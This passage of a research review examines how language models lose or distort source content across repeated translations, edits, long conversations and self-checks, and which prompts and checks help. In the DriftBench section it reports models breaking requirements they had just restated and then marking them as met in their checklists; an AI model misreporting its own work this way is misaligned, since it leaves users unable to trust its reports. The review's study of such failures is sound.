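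The inequality does not show how quickly a text loses information. A perfect paraphraser would lose none of the meaning, however often it ran.

### A hundred round trips of translation

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss by having models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. The 450 texts, each 100 to 200 words long, came in equal numbers from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, both small.

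In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. Llama repeatedly translated the story into Thai and back. In the version after ten round trips, a bus was fined and a large rock had replaced the slabs. In the version after 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation following a collision with a rock and an explosion.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FActScore to check the claims in each new version against the original. This detects changed and invented facts but not missing ones, so a version that mentioned only the stomach upset from the magnesium trial would get a perfect score.

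The intermediate language made a large difference. Both models preserved facts best with French, German and Dutch, and usually worst with Thai. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less text in some of the languages during training. They report that Mistral's score on news fell by an average of 0.007 per round trip with French and 0.038 with Thai, on a scale from 0 to 1. These averages are useful for ranking the languages, but the loss with Thai cannot have continued at that rate, since 100 steps of 0.038 would exceed the scale.

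The loss can be uneven in more complicated chains. The table gives the share of claims that the original text still supported when several models took turns and each round passed through more than one language.

| Languages between English and English | Models | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| French and Thai | Llama, Mistral | 6.3% | 4% |
| French and Thai | Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2 9B | 7.5% | 4% |
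| French, Thai, Chinese and German | Llama, Mistral | 5.4% | 4% |

Nearly all the damage happened in the first ten rounds. The chain with four intermediate languages lost facts fastest, but each of its rounds took five translations instead of three, so the extra translations could explain the difference.

Paraphrasing is closer to what a user does with a summary than translation is. In a smaller test on 30 news articles, Mohamed and colleagues told models to rephrase a passage 100 times in succession "while preserving all the original meaning and without losing any context". The texts still lost facts, and the loss had not clearly stopped by the hundredth version. Llama on its own preserved the facts best, and a chain alternating between Llama, Mistral and Gemma preserved them worst. The experiments included no chain of human writers, so they do not show whether these models distort a text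 more than people would.

### Stricter prompts and lower temperatures

Mohamed and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the prompt matters by having Llama repeatedly translate 30 news articles. In the simplest prompt, they asked only for a translation. In their usual prompt, they asked the model to preserve all the original meaning, and in the strictest, they told it not to "add, omit, or modify any details". The model preserved more of the facts when the wording was stricter. They did not repeat this test with paraphrasing, where the model has more freedom to change the wording.

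Temperature also had a clear effect. In French round trips at a temperature close to zero, Llama lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then almost none. At temperature 1, it was still losing facts after 100 rounds.

One article in the test was about fines for the English and Irish football associations. After 100 round trips near temperature zero, the text still said that people had booed the national anthems before a match. At 0.75, it said that the anthems "were deemed offensive", which misstates the offence. At 1, it mentioned only "incidents" before the match, which may be accurate but leaves out the point of the story.

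### Chains that go round in circles

Geng and colleagues suggest a reason why a low temperature can stop the loss. With greedy decoding, which is equivalent to temperature zero, the same input should produce the same output, so once a sentence recurs, the chain must repeat itself.

In one experiment, four models each paraphrased the first sentence of 450 documents 50 times in succession. With greedy decoding, most chains of paraphrases soon stopped changing or began to alternate between a few versions. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue".

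A chain of paraphrases can settle into a loop and still be unfaithful to the original. Llama 3.1 8B changed the same sentence to "The story commences with a prologue" on the first pass, then alternated between "The narrative begins" and "The story commences" and never returned to the original "We".

A higher temperature lets a chain leave a loop. The researchers ran GPT-4o mini for 500 passes at temperature 0.7.

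| Measure | Film scripts | Book summaries | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of different sentences in the first 50 passes | 24.1 | 24.2 | 30.7 |
| Average number of different sentences in all 500 passes | 104.2 | 105.6 | 162.8 |
| Chains with a sentence in the last 50 passes that had not appeared before | 67.3% | 66.0% | 76.0% |
| Chains with three or fewer different sentences in the last 50 passes | 7.3% | 11.3% | 5.3% |

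Most chains were still producing new wordings after 450 passes, although they also often returned to a small set of sentences. In the same experiment with whole paragraphs, few paragraphs repeated exactly within 50 passes, but individual sentences within them did recur.

These figures count any difference in wording as a new sentence. A model could produce 100 different sentences that all mean the same thing, or settle on one sentence that is wrong. The results therefore do not contradict Mohamed and colleagues, who measured facts. The two studies suggest that a low temperature limits how far a text drifts after the first few passes, but not during them.

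### Twenty edits to a working document

Newer and larger models also lose content when they work on their own output. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, fiction and code.

The method pairs each instruction with its reverse, so it doesn't need a correct answer for every edit. For example, a model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense and then merges them back in date order. A perfect model would recover the original document, so any difference is an error. Each instruction starts a new session, in which the model receives the latest files but not the earlier conversation. Ten pairs make a chain of 20 edits.

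A separate program for each field compares the final document with the original. For recipes, ingredients count for 40% of the score, steps for 40% and tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms does not. The table shows the average scores for seven of the models.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
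| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2% | 74.9% | 66.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The paper's headline loss of 25% is the average for the top three models. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost 19%. These were strong models in April 2026, but developers have released newer ones since.

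A short test did not reliably predict the result of a long one. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits and 16 points apart after 20. The loss also slowed. If GPT-5.4 had kept 94.3% of what remained in every pair of edits, it would have been at 56% after 20 edits instead of 71.5%. But the loss continued, and GPT-5.4 fell below 60% when Laban and colleagues extended the chain to 100 edits.

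Most of the loss came from a few large failures, although the averages make it look gradual. Drops of at least 10 points in a single pair of edits accounted for about 80% or more of each model's total loss. About 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains and 55% of GPT-5.4's had at least one such drop. A user who checked a few successful edits could easily conclude that the model was reliable. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to notice.

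Larger documents made the problem worse. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000. Removing irrelevant files from the prompt raised its score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Giving four GPT models tools for editing files and running code lowered their final scores by an average of 6 points. Laban and colleagues used a basic set of tools and acknowledge that a better one might give better results.

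Editing is only a partial proxy for summarising. In DELEGATE-52 all the content should come back, whereas a summary has to leave things out. Many of the edits also sort, classify or split a file, which is unlike paraphrasing. The scoring doesn't always measure emphasis either. Shuffling a recipe's ingredients does not lower the score, but moving stomach upset to the start of a summary changes how people read it.

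The benchmark is more relevant to users who keep revising the same summary. They can avoid the accumulated loss by having the model work from the source text each time instead of from the previous summary.

### When earlier replies outweigh the instruction

In a long conversation, the source text and the instruction usually remain in the prompt, but they make up a shrinking share of it as the model's own earlier replies accumulate.

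Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, tested how this affects how well models follow simple rules. They used 28 instructions that a program can check, such as "Respond in three sentences" or a ban on the word "hate". They filled conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns with ready-made questions and answers, then checked whether the model's next reply followed the rule. The four models were Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3, all old by 2026.

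The researchers rewrote the ready-made answers earlier in the conversation so that all of them followed the rule or all of them broke it. They also stated the rule in the first turn, in every turn or not at all. The earlier answers had more effect than the placement of the rule. Earlier answers that followed the rule were enough to get the two smaller models to follow it, even if the conversation never stated it. All four models did best when every turn repeated the rule and the earlier answers followed it.

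This fits how language models work, since repeated patterns in the prompt make similar continuations more likely. So if a model ends its first few summaries with a question, later summaries in that conversation may be more likely to end with one too. Robinette and colleagues did not test this.

In another experiment, they filled the conversation with answers that followed the rules, then inserted one that broke them five turns before the final test. The model itself wrote the replies in between. The table shows how often Gemma 2 27B then followed the rules. In the last column, the user repeated the rule after each reply that broke it.

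| Length | Style rules | Security and alignment rules | All rules | All rules, with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 84% | 65% | 74% | 79% |
| 25 turns | 9% | 55% | 34% | 78% |
| 50 turns | 2% | 58% | 32% | 76% |

Every conversation contained the inserted mistake, so length alone does not explain the fall from 74% to 32%. Gemma 7B showed no such fall, following 55% of the rules at 10 turns and 57.5% at 50. Reminders removed almost all of the decline in Gemma 2 27B.

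Another remedy, replacing the conversation with a summary of it, kept Gemma 2 27B's score at 79% after 50 turns. Changing the model's attention mechanism to give the instruction a fixed share of the weight also helped Gemma 2 27B, raising its score to 81%, but it lowered Gemma 7B's to 39%.

A source-only instruction is more like the security and alignment rules, most of which forbid something, than like a rule about style. Those rules held up much better, possibly because a model can obey them by accident. It can explain photosynthesis without using the word "hate" even if it has ignored the ban. A ban on outside facts is harder to obey by accident. The reminders also depended on a program that could detect each broken rule, and detecting an unsupported claim is much harder than counting sentences.

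### Restating a rule while breaking it

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) found that models in a test called DriftBench stopped following instructions they could still retrieve from the conversation. Seven models each developed research proposals from 38 briefs, which contained firm requirements such as a limit on resources. Over six turns, the user asked for changes like "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component".

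After each of the first five turns, the models had to restate the brief's requirements in a separate copy of the conversation, and they did so almost perfectly. Two judge models then scored whether each final proposal met all the requirements. The table shows the share of proposals that stretched or broke at least one requirement the model had just restated correctly.

| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
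|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The rates depend heavily on the judge, and both judges scored models from their own families. Most of the failures were mild, even where the table shows the highest rates. With Claude as judge, 91% of them stretched a requirement without clearly breaking it. People who rated a sample of 109 proposals confirmed the increase, finding an outright violation in 7.7% of those written in one turn and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

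Some of these departures were present from the first turn. When Claude scored Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's proposals turn by turn, 42% fell short after the first turn, before any pressure. The share rose to 79% after the second turn and 87% after the fifth. GPT-5.4 showed no comparable jump.

What the user asks for seems to matter more than the number of turns. On a scale from 0 to 4, average adherence was 3.77 for a single turn, 3.66 when the user only said "Continue", and 3.45 when the user asked for improvements. A different judge scored one of the models in the "Continue" condition, so the comparison is approximate. Six turns are also too few to test the effect of a long conversation. Kruthof chose that length to keep disobedience separate from forgetting.

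Some of the behaviour may be a reasonable response to conflicting requests. A user who asks for one more component might be willing to exceed the original budget. Similarly, a user who first says to add nothing to a summary and later asks for a more engaging version might accept some additions. But a model that detects a conflict should point it out, and the models rarely did. Commercial models departed from a requirement in 282 cases and openly renegotiated it in only two. Their final checklists mentioned the requirement in up to 229 of the 282 cases and marked it as met in 223.

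Some models failed less often when the user added two turns to the conversation that had them go over the brief again. The failure rate fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3 and from 99% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which GPT-5.4 judged in this comparison. It barely changed for Llama 3.3 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Whether drift levels off

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues argue that drift in conversation does not keep growing. They gave three open models and a reference model, GPT-4.1, the same conversation. At each turn, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each open model's next-token probabilities and GPT-4.1's.

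In one task, the model had to keep to three bullet points in a formal tone while the user asked for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. In another, it played a customer shopping or booking a flight. The divergence fluctuated from turn to turn but did not rise steadily in either task.

The researchers describe this as an equilibrium. If *D*ₜ is the divergence at turn *t*, they fit the line

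*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ

When *b* is negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise, and no change is expected at a level of −*a* ÷ *b*. For Llama 3.1 8B, this level was 20.4, and reminding the model of its goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered it to 17.6. Reminders also raised a judge model's ratings of all three models by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale.

The negative slope is weaker evidence of a restoring force than it seems. If the divergence at each turn were an independent random draw around a fixed average, a high value would still tend to precede a lower one, and the correlation between *D*ₜ and the next change would be about −0.71. Dongre and colleagues report correlations below −0.7 and interpret them as a restoring force, but random variation could produce similar correlations. Divergence did not grow steadily over the short conversations tested,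 but the results do not show what would happen over 50 turns.

Divergence from GPT-4.1 is also different from departure from a source text. A model could summarise a text faithfully in a style GPT-4.1 would be unlikely to use, or both models could omit the same important point.

### Emphasis under a standing source-only instruction

None of these three studies tracks how a summary's emphasis changes from turn to turn while the model is under instruction to use only the source. Robinette and colleagues tested formatting rules and forbidden words, Kruthof tested research proposals, and Dongre and colleagues measured closeness to another model. Their results make such drift plausible but do not give a rate for it.

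Researchers could test for drift directly by keeping the magnesium text and the source-only instruction in the prompt and asking for a new summary every few turns. In some conversations they would use neutral requests, such as "Summarise it again", and in others they would ask for something shorter or more engaging. They would record which of the four points each summary included, their order and how much space each took up. They would also need to compare these summaries with ones written in fresh conversations from the same requests, because asking for a more engaging version can change the emphasis on the first turn.

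## Rewording the instruction and asking the model to check itself

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy because it needs no new software and no access to the model's weights. The table shows the results of six studies in which researchers added an instruction or made one stricter.

| Study | Added instruction | Departure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi | Answer only from the material and say where it has a gap | Claims added on uncovered parts | Fell from 71% to 0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and from 90% to 6% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
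| Mohamed and colleagues | Do not add, omit or modify details | Facts lost in repeated translation | Fewer facts lost |
| Belem and colleagues | Keep the meaning, do not hallucinate, keep claims as certain as they are | Changed certainty | Fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news style |
| Zahraei and colleagues | Report only what the document states, without knowledge, opinion or judgment | Altered claims that conflict with training | Faithfulness rose by 17.5 points in GPT-4o and fell by 6.6 in Gemma 3 12B |
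| Wan and colleagues | Focus on the documents in the middle | Unfaithful sentences about those documents | Improved on two of five datasets |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Do not introduce inaccuracies | Conclusions broader than the source | Odds 1.9 times as high |

### What the more successful wordings have in common

These studies used different models, tasks and measures, so comparing their wordings can suggest why some worked better than others but does not test those reasons.

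Mohammadi's instruction, which had the largest effect, requires the model to say when the source lacks information it needs. With only a ban on outside knowledge, a model might have three questions to answer, material for two, and no guidance on how to handle the third.

The more successful instructions also specify the fault to avoid. Belem and colleagues reduced strengthening most with the line about certainty, whereas "inaccuracies" in Peters and Chin-Yee's prompt could refer to almost any error. The faults that remained in Mohammadi's test were ones his instruction didn't cover. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "No", and "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". Both answers come from the material, so a model could give them without outside knowledge.

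Letting a model add a disclaimer may also help. When Zahraei and colleagues banned the separate notes that Gemma 3 12B had been adding, it altered more claims, although Gemma 3 27B improved under the same ban. In another of their tests, 19 open models had to say whether a document supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither, going only by the document. The short answer left little room for a separate note, and on safety topics the gap in faithfulness between accepted and conflicting claims still averaged 33 points.

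Models do not always decline to summarise when the prompt allows them to. In the 2024 experiment with subtopics that the documents did not discuss, models often wrote a summary even though the prompt gave them a phrase for declining.

An instruction that combines these features might read: "Use only the text below. Keep every claim as certain and as specific as it is in the text. Leave out anything the text does not cover. If a claim seems wrong, report it as written and put your objection in a separate note." None of the six studies tested this combination. A user who wants no comments would have to drop the instruction's last sentence, but some models might then change the claim instead.

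### Prohibitions and positive wording

Peters and Chin-Yee's result could mean that telling a model not to do something makes it more likely to do it. The other rows of the table give little support for this as a general rule. Zahraei and colleagues' prompt consists largely of prohibitions, and most models were more faithful with it. But most of the prompts in the table mix prohibitions with positive requests, so we can't separate the effects of the two.

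*Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) compares ten wordings on only one question, about a passage that places Paris in Asia. Each wording ran once with a request for a one-word answer and once without. The model gave the passage's answer in only four of the 20 runs and the true answer in the other 16. An instruction to use only the context failed both times. The only wording that worked both times was an instruction to follow the passage strictly, even if it was false. Telling the model to ignore what it knew, or that the passage was fiction, worked when the model was asked for a one-word answer, but without that request it objected.

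One question is far too few to rank wordings, but the result fits the comparison above, because "even if false" covers conflicts between the passage and the model's training, while "only use the context" does not explicitly address them.

General encouragement seems to do much less. Zahraei and colleagues ran their tests with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that described the model as a helpful assistant. The prompt changed the gap by no more than 5 points for almost all the models.

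### When the evidence is missing and when it is wrong

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared an instruction to answer only from the source with the same instruction plus permission to withhold an answer. Three small models (Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) each answered 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, using five passages per question.

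The passages came in several versions. The supportive version contained the answer, and the missing version covered a related subject but did not contain it. For the misleading version, Setiawan replaced the answer in a passage with a false one, for example by changing the named singer of a song from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. A clean replacement was possible for 532 of the 1,000 questions. The table shows how often the models answered instead of withholding, averaged over the three models and two collections.

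| Prompt | Evidence missing | Evidence misleading | Evidence supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the context | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| The same, and withhold if the context is insufficient | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| The same, after reasoning step by step about whether it is sufficient | 0.0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |

When the prompt allowed models to withhold an answer, they almost never answered without evidence. Most of the improvement came from Phi-4-mini on Natural Questions, where the rate of such answers fell from 26.7% to 1.0%. The other models seldom answered without evidence even under the basic prompt, perhaps because the required output format already listed "abstain" as an option.

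When the passages were supportive, the permission led the models to stop answering 378 questions that they had answered under the basic prompt. Just over half of those answers had been wrong, but 46% had been correct.

With misleading passages, the models still answered 41.6% of the questions. Their instruction is to consider whether the context contains enough information, and the altered passage does, although the information is false. Step-by-step reasoning about sufficiency does not help much, for the same reason. The models withheld answers more often on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Setiawan suggests that a false name there often breaks the link between the passages, so the model detects an inconsistency without identifying the falsehood.

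Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure, which is the wrong standard for a user who wants a faithful summary. A model that reads the altered passage and answers "Anne Archer" has reported what the source says. When the model was allowed to withhold an answer, 63% of the answers repeated the planted name, and 3% gave the true answer, which the passages did not contain. The rest matched neither, but some of them may also be faithful, because a shortened version of the planted name would not count as a match. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models disobey instructions to use only the source, though it is good evidence that following such an instruction does not protect a reader from a bad source.

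### Limiting the length

A shorter summary has fewer claims that could be wrong. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) tested a 50-word limit on summaries of 100 Arabic texts. Five judge models, most of which had also written summaries, labelled each summary as accurate or inaccurate. The share of inaccurate verdicts fell from 7.20% without the limit to 5.04% with it, which they present as a 30% reduction in unfaithfulness.

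The published figures show that this reduction depends on one judge. The table covers the five models that wrote summaries under both conditions, so each judge gave 500 verdicts per column.

| Judge | Inaccurate verdicts, no limit | Inaccurate verdicts, 50-word limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67 | 11 |
| Jais 70B | 89 | 91 |
| ALLaM | 16 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 182 | 126 |

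Llama's count of inaccurate verdicts fell by 56, which accounts for the entire drop in the total, because the other four judges together gave 115 in each condition. Llama may have found real errors that the others missed, or it may be stricter with long summaries. The paper's significance test does not show which explanation is right, because it treats the five verdicts on the same summary as independent.

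Alotaibi and colleagues accept that fewer words leave less room for error, but they argue that this cannot explain the whole effect, partly because Jais 70B became less faithful under the limit. However, the rates they cite for Jais, 15.67% and 18.2%, are the shares of other models' summaries and its own that it marked as inaccurate when acting as a judge. Jais wrote summaries only in the test without a limit.

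A length limit could also make models strengthen claims more. Mohammadi found that models often strengthened a claim by compressing it into a yes or no, and Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound certain. A limit is probably safer if the model meets it by dropping whole points rather than the qualifications on the points it keeps.

### Why studies disagree about temperature

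Low temperatures reduced errors in tests by Peters and Chin-Yee and by Mohamed and colleagues. But in tests by Belem and colleagues, a temperature of zero made changes in certainty more common, most of all in Llama 3.3 70B.

These results may be compatible, because a low temperature removes rare errors but makes common ones more frequent. Suppose a model at temperature 1 changes "may help" to "helps" 60% of the time. At temperature 0 it always picks the more likely wording, so it makes the error every time. But if it makes the change only 2% of the time at temperature 1, the error disappears at temperature 0.

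Rare errors matter most when there are many chances to make them. With a 2% risk at each step, a chain of 100 rewrites has an 87% chance of at least one error. This could explain the clear benefit in Mohamed and colleagues' chains. Similarly, Peters and Chin-Yee count a whole summary as generalised if it reports even one result in the present tense. If each of five results has a 15% risk of being reported that way, 56% of summaries will count as generalised.

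Belem and colleagues, by contrast, mostly tested single sentences, where rare errors have little chance to add up. They also excluded the least probable words when sampling at temperature 1, which may already have prevented many of the errors a lower temperature would remove. None of the three studies tested this explanation.

Setting the temperature to zero does not prevent errors. Zahraei et al. and Setiawan used that setting, or its equivalent, for all their main tests, and models still altered claims and answered from misleading passages.

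### How a self-check works

In a self-check, the model writes a draft, lists the claims in it, compares each one with the source text and revises the draft. Suppose a model drafts this summary of the magnesium trial: "In a 12-week trial, 84 adults with mild insomnia took magnesium. They fell asleep 9 minutes sooner and slept better."

| Claim in the draft | Relevant part of the source text | Verdict |
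|---|---|---|
| The trial lasted 12 weeks | "In a 12-week trial" | Supported |
| 84 adults with mild insomnia took magnesium | They "took either a magnesium supplement or a placebo" | Misread |
| They fell asleep 9 minutes sooner | "an average of 9 minutes sooner than the placebo group" | Too strong |
| They slept better | None | Unsupported |

The revision could read, "In a 12-week trial of 84 adults with mild insomnia, those who took magnesium fell asleep 9 minutes sooner on average than those who took a placebo."

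Two well-known methods from 2023 use variations on this cycle. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its draft and rewrites it, and can repeat the process. In Chain-of-Verification, it writes questions that would expose errors in the draft, answers them and revises. It can answer the questions without seeing the draft, which should make it less likely to repeat the draft's mistakes.

### Why a model may pass its own mistakes

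The model that checks the draft has the same weights as the model that wrote it. If it took a sentence in the source to mean that all 84 adults received magnesium, it may read that sentence the same way during the check and mark the claim as supported.

In Mohammadi's comparison of judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 found far fewer added claims in its own source-only answers than Claude Sonnet 5.5 found in the same answers. If Sonnet was right, Haiku missed most of its own additions, even with a detailed rubric and a separate verdict for each part. In their final checklists, models in Kruthof's test similarly marked as met most of the requirements they had departed from.

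A stricter checker would wrongly flag some faithful paraphrases. In the last round of hand labelling, Mohammadi reread the parts on which he and Haiku had disagreed and found that Haiku had missed three strengthened answers, while he had wrongly flagged three close paraphrases. A model that made the same mistakes as Mohammadi when checking itself would rewrite sentences that were already faithful.

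A model may also judge its draft differently when the draft is in the conversation. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports that a confident earlier reply from the assistant made models less willing to withhold an answer. With neutral evidence, the rate of withholding fell by 31.9 percentage points for Gemma and 6.7 for gpt-oss. When a user insisted on a claim instead, the rate rose by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 for Qwen3.5. The user also asked the model to confirm the claim, so the increase may come from that request as much as from the insistence.

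If summaries behave the same way, it would be better to check each claim in a new conversation containing only the source text and that claim, and to ask the model whether the text confirms the claim. This would remove the influence of the confidently worded draft, but it would not prevent a misreading that comes from the model's weights.

Checking claim by claim also makes omissions easier to spot. A model asked whether a whole summary is accurate can reply "yes" without checking any particular sentence. If it has to copy out each claim with the source passage that supports it, a missing "on average" is visible when the two are compared. A reader can also check the copied passages quickly. However, the model must copy each claim exactly, because a reworded version may drop or restore the word that needs checking.

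### When reasoning and checking do harm

None of the studies discussed here tests the full cycle of listing a summary's claims, checking them and revising them. Several test parts of it, with mixed results.

Step-by-step reasoning widened the gap in faithfulness for most of the models Zahraei and colleagues tested, and the content of that reasoning suggests why. On documents with conflicting claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued in 65.1% of its reasoning that the document was misinformation or untrustworthy, and used this as grounds for not reporting the claim. GPT-4o most often failed by discussing the document's structure or style, then changing the claim in the summary without mentioning the change. DeepSeek-V3 reasoned faithfully 81.3% of the time. A self-check therefore needs to ask whether the source text supports the summary, since an open request to think about the text can lead the model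 to judge whether the text is true.

Setiawan tested a check in which the model answered each question once from the passages and once from memory, and the software withheld the answer if the two conflicted. With misleading passages, this reduced the share of questions answered from 41.6% to 13.3%. But it also discarded about half of the correct answers that the models gave from supportive passages. The check was of little use when the model could not answer confidently from memory. Phi-4-mini declined to answer 95% of HotpotQA questions from memory, and the share it answered with misleading passages barely changed. The check is also unsuited to tasks that must rely only on the source, because it withholds answers that differ from the model's memory.

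A vague request to reconsider can by itself make a model's answers worse. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions, then repeated a short challenge nine times without giving any new information. The table shows accuracy on mathematics questions for the first answer and at its lowest point.

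| Challenge | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 41.4% to 36.4% | 31.6% to 26.8% |
| "Think again" | 40.7% to 30.1% | 30.3% to 24.6% |
| "You are wrong" | 41.0% to 29.1% | 31.5% to 19.1% |

When Gemini was asked the question again without a challenge, its accuracy changed by less than 3 points, so the challenges caused most of the decline. These are old, fairly weak models, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell less. The questions also came with no source text. A model checking a summary can compare each claim with the source, which gives it a better basis for keeping correct claims, so the losses would probably be smaller for summaries.

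He and colleagues' mathematical model is useful beyond their test. They treat each answer as either right or wrong and estimate how often a challenge switches it from one to the other. The same reasoning applies to the claims in a summary. Let *a* be the share of claims that the source text supports, *h* the share of supported claims that a check spoils, and *r* the share of unsupported claims that it repairs. After one check, the share of supported claims is

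*a*′ = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

The check improves the summary only if (1 − *a*)*r* is greater than *ah*, where *a* is the share of the draft's claims that are supported, *r* is the share of unsupported claims that the check repairs, and *h* is the share of supported claims that it spoils. For example, if 95% of claims are supported, a check that repairs 60% of the unsupported claims but spoils 4% of the supported ones lowers the share of supported claims to 94.2%. For a given repair rate, a better draft requires a check that spoils a smaller share of the supported claims.

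If those rates stay the same, repeated checks move the share towards *r* ÷ (*r* + *h*), which is 93.75% in this example, whatever the quality of the first draft. This also helps explain an apparent case of self-correction, in which GPT-4.1 nano started at about 10% accuracy on a set of very hard questions and gained about 2 points as the challenges continued. He and colleagues suggest that the model may have been switching answers at random, which can raise accuracy when nearly all the first answers are wrong.

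This kind of damage also occurs when models work on texts. When Liao and colleagues had models criticise and revise their own paragraphs, the models retracted claims that the papers supported as well as claims they did not. When Belem, Maekawa and colleagues deleted suspect bullet points from summaries, they lost relevant content along with the hallucinations. Having models reread the instructions was safer in Kruthof's test, where it helped some models and made little difference to others.

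### Omissions

A list of the draft's claims cannot show what the draft left out. The revised magnesium summary passes every check in the example but does not mention that total sleep time was unchanged.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes how LLM judges have difficulty confirming omissions when they evaluate clinical notes written by AI. A judge can quote a wrong dose, but it has nothing to quote when the note omits an allergy. When a panel of judges reviewed suspected errors, it upheld 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses, 24.6% of the suspected fabrications and only 6.1% of the suspected omissions.

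The remedy is to check in the other direction as well, by listing the points in the source text and looking for each one in the summary. The model can then look for specific points instead of searching for whatever is missing. In the clinical study, an automated search for better judge prompts arrived at the same approach. The winning prompt had the judge list the items one by one.

A summary has to leave things out, so the second list will always contain missing points. The model can list the unchanged sleep time as missing, but someone still has to decide whether it belongs in the summary. The instruction can settle this in advance by naming the points to keep, such as the main result, any result that showed no difference, and side effects.

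## Retrieval, outside checkers and training

Instructions and self-checks depend on the model following directions and detecting its own mistakes. Other remedies add software around the model, change how that software picks each word, or retrain the model.

### How retrieval grounding works

Retrieval grounding makes a model write from selected passages and show where each statement came from. It usually has four steps:

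1. Software splits the source text into passages, such as paragraphs or sentences.
2. It ranks the passages by how well they match the request and keeps the best ones. A common ranking formula, BM25, counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. Other systems compare embeddings.
3. The model writes its answer from the passages that remain.
4. The model gives each sentence a citation to the passage that supports it.

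The selection can distort a summary. Suppose a user asks what the supplement did in the invented magnesium trial. Ranking sentences by the words they share with the question could drop the sentence about total sleep time, because it is the only one in the text without the word "supplement". The source text would support everything in the summary, but the reader would not learn that total sleep time did not increase.

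Retrieval is most useful for collections of documents that are too large for a prompt. If the whole text is already in the prompt, selecting passages from it gives the model no new information, and the model can still give a dose of 200 mg from its weights instead of using the text. Selecting passages may help with very long prompts, since Laban and colleagues found that removing irrelevant files improved GPT-5.4's edits. With a short text, any benefit has to come from making the model quote or cite.

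### Quoting or citing before summarising

Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, compared a plain request for a summary with eight more elaborate methods. They used GPT-4.1 on eight datasets that included news, conversations, scientific papers and novels. In one method, the model had to link each summary sentence to numbered sentences in the source. In another, it extracted the most important sentences, then wrote the summary with both the extract and the full document in the prompt.

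The plain request scored above the average for all the set-ups on AlignScore, an automatic measure of faithfulness, while most of the elaborate methods scored only about 60 to 62 out of 100. The reasoning models GPT-5, o1 and o3, which received only the plain request, were more faithful than GPT-4.1 with any of the eight methods. However, giving the reasoning models a larger reasoning budget did not reliably improve their summaries and sometimes made them less faithful.

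Extracting sentences first may have helped little because the full document stayed in the prompt, so the model was not restricted to the extract. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) reports a clearer benefit for summaries of retrieved documents. Summaries made of copied sentences were the most faithful, as measured by the detector MiniCheck. Summaries that a model wrote from extracted sentences were almost as faithful and closer to the reference answers.

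Copying a sentence preserves qualifiers such as "may" and "on average", so it is the surest way to avoid strengthening the claim within that sentence. The copied sentence can still mislead if the qualification was in the sentence before it.

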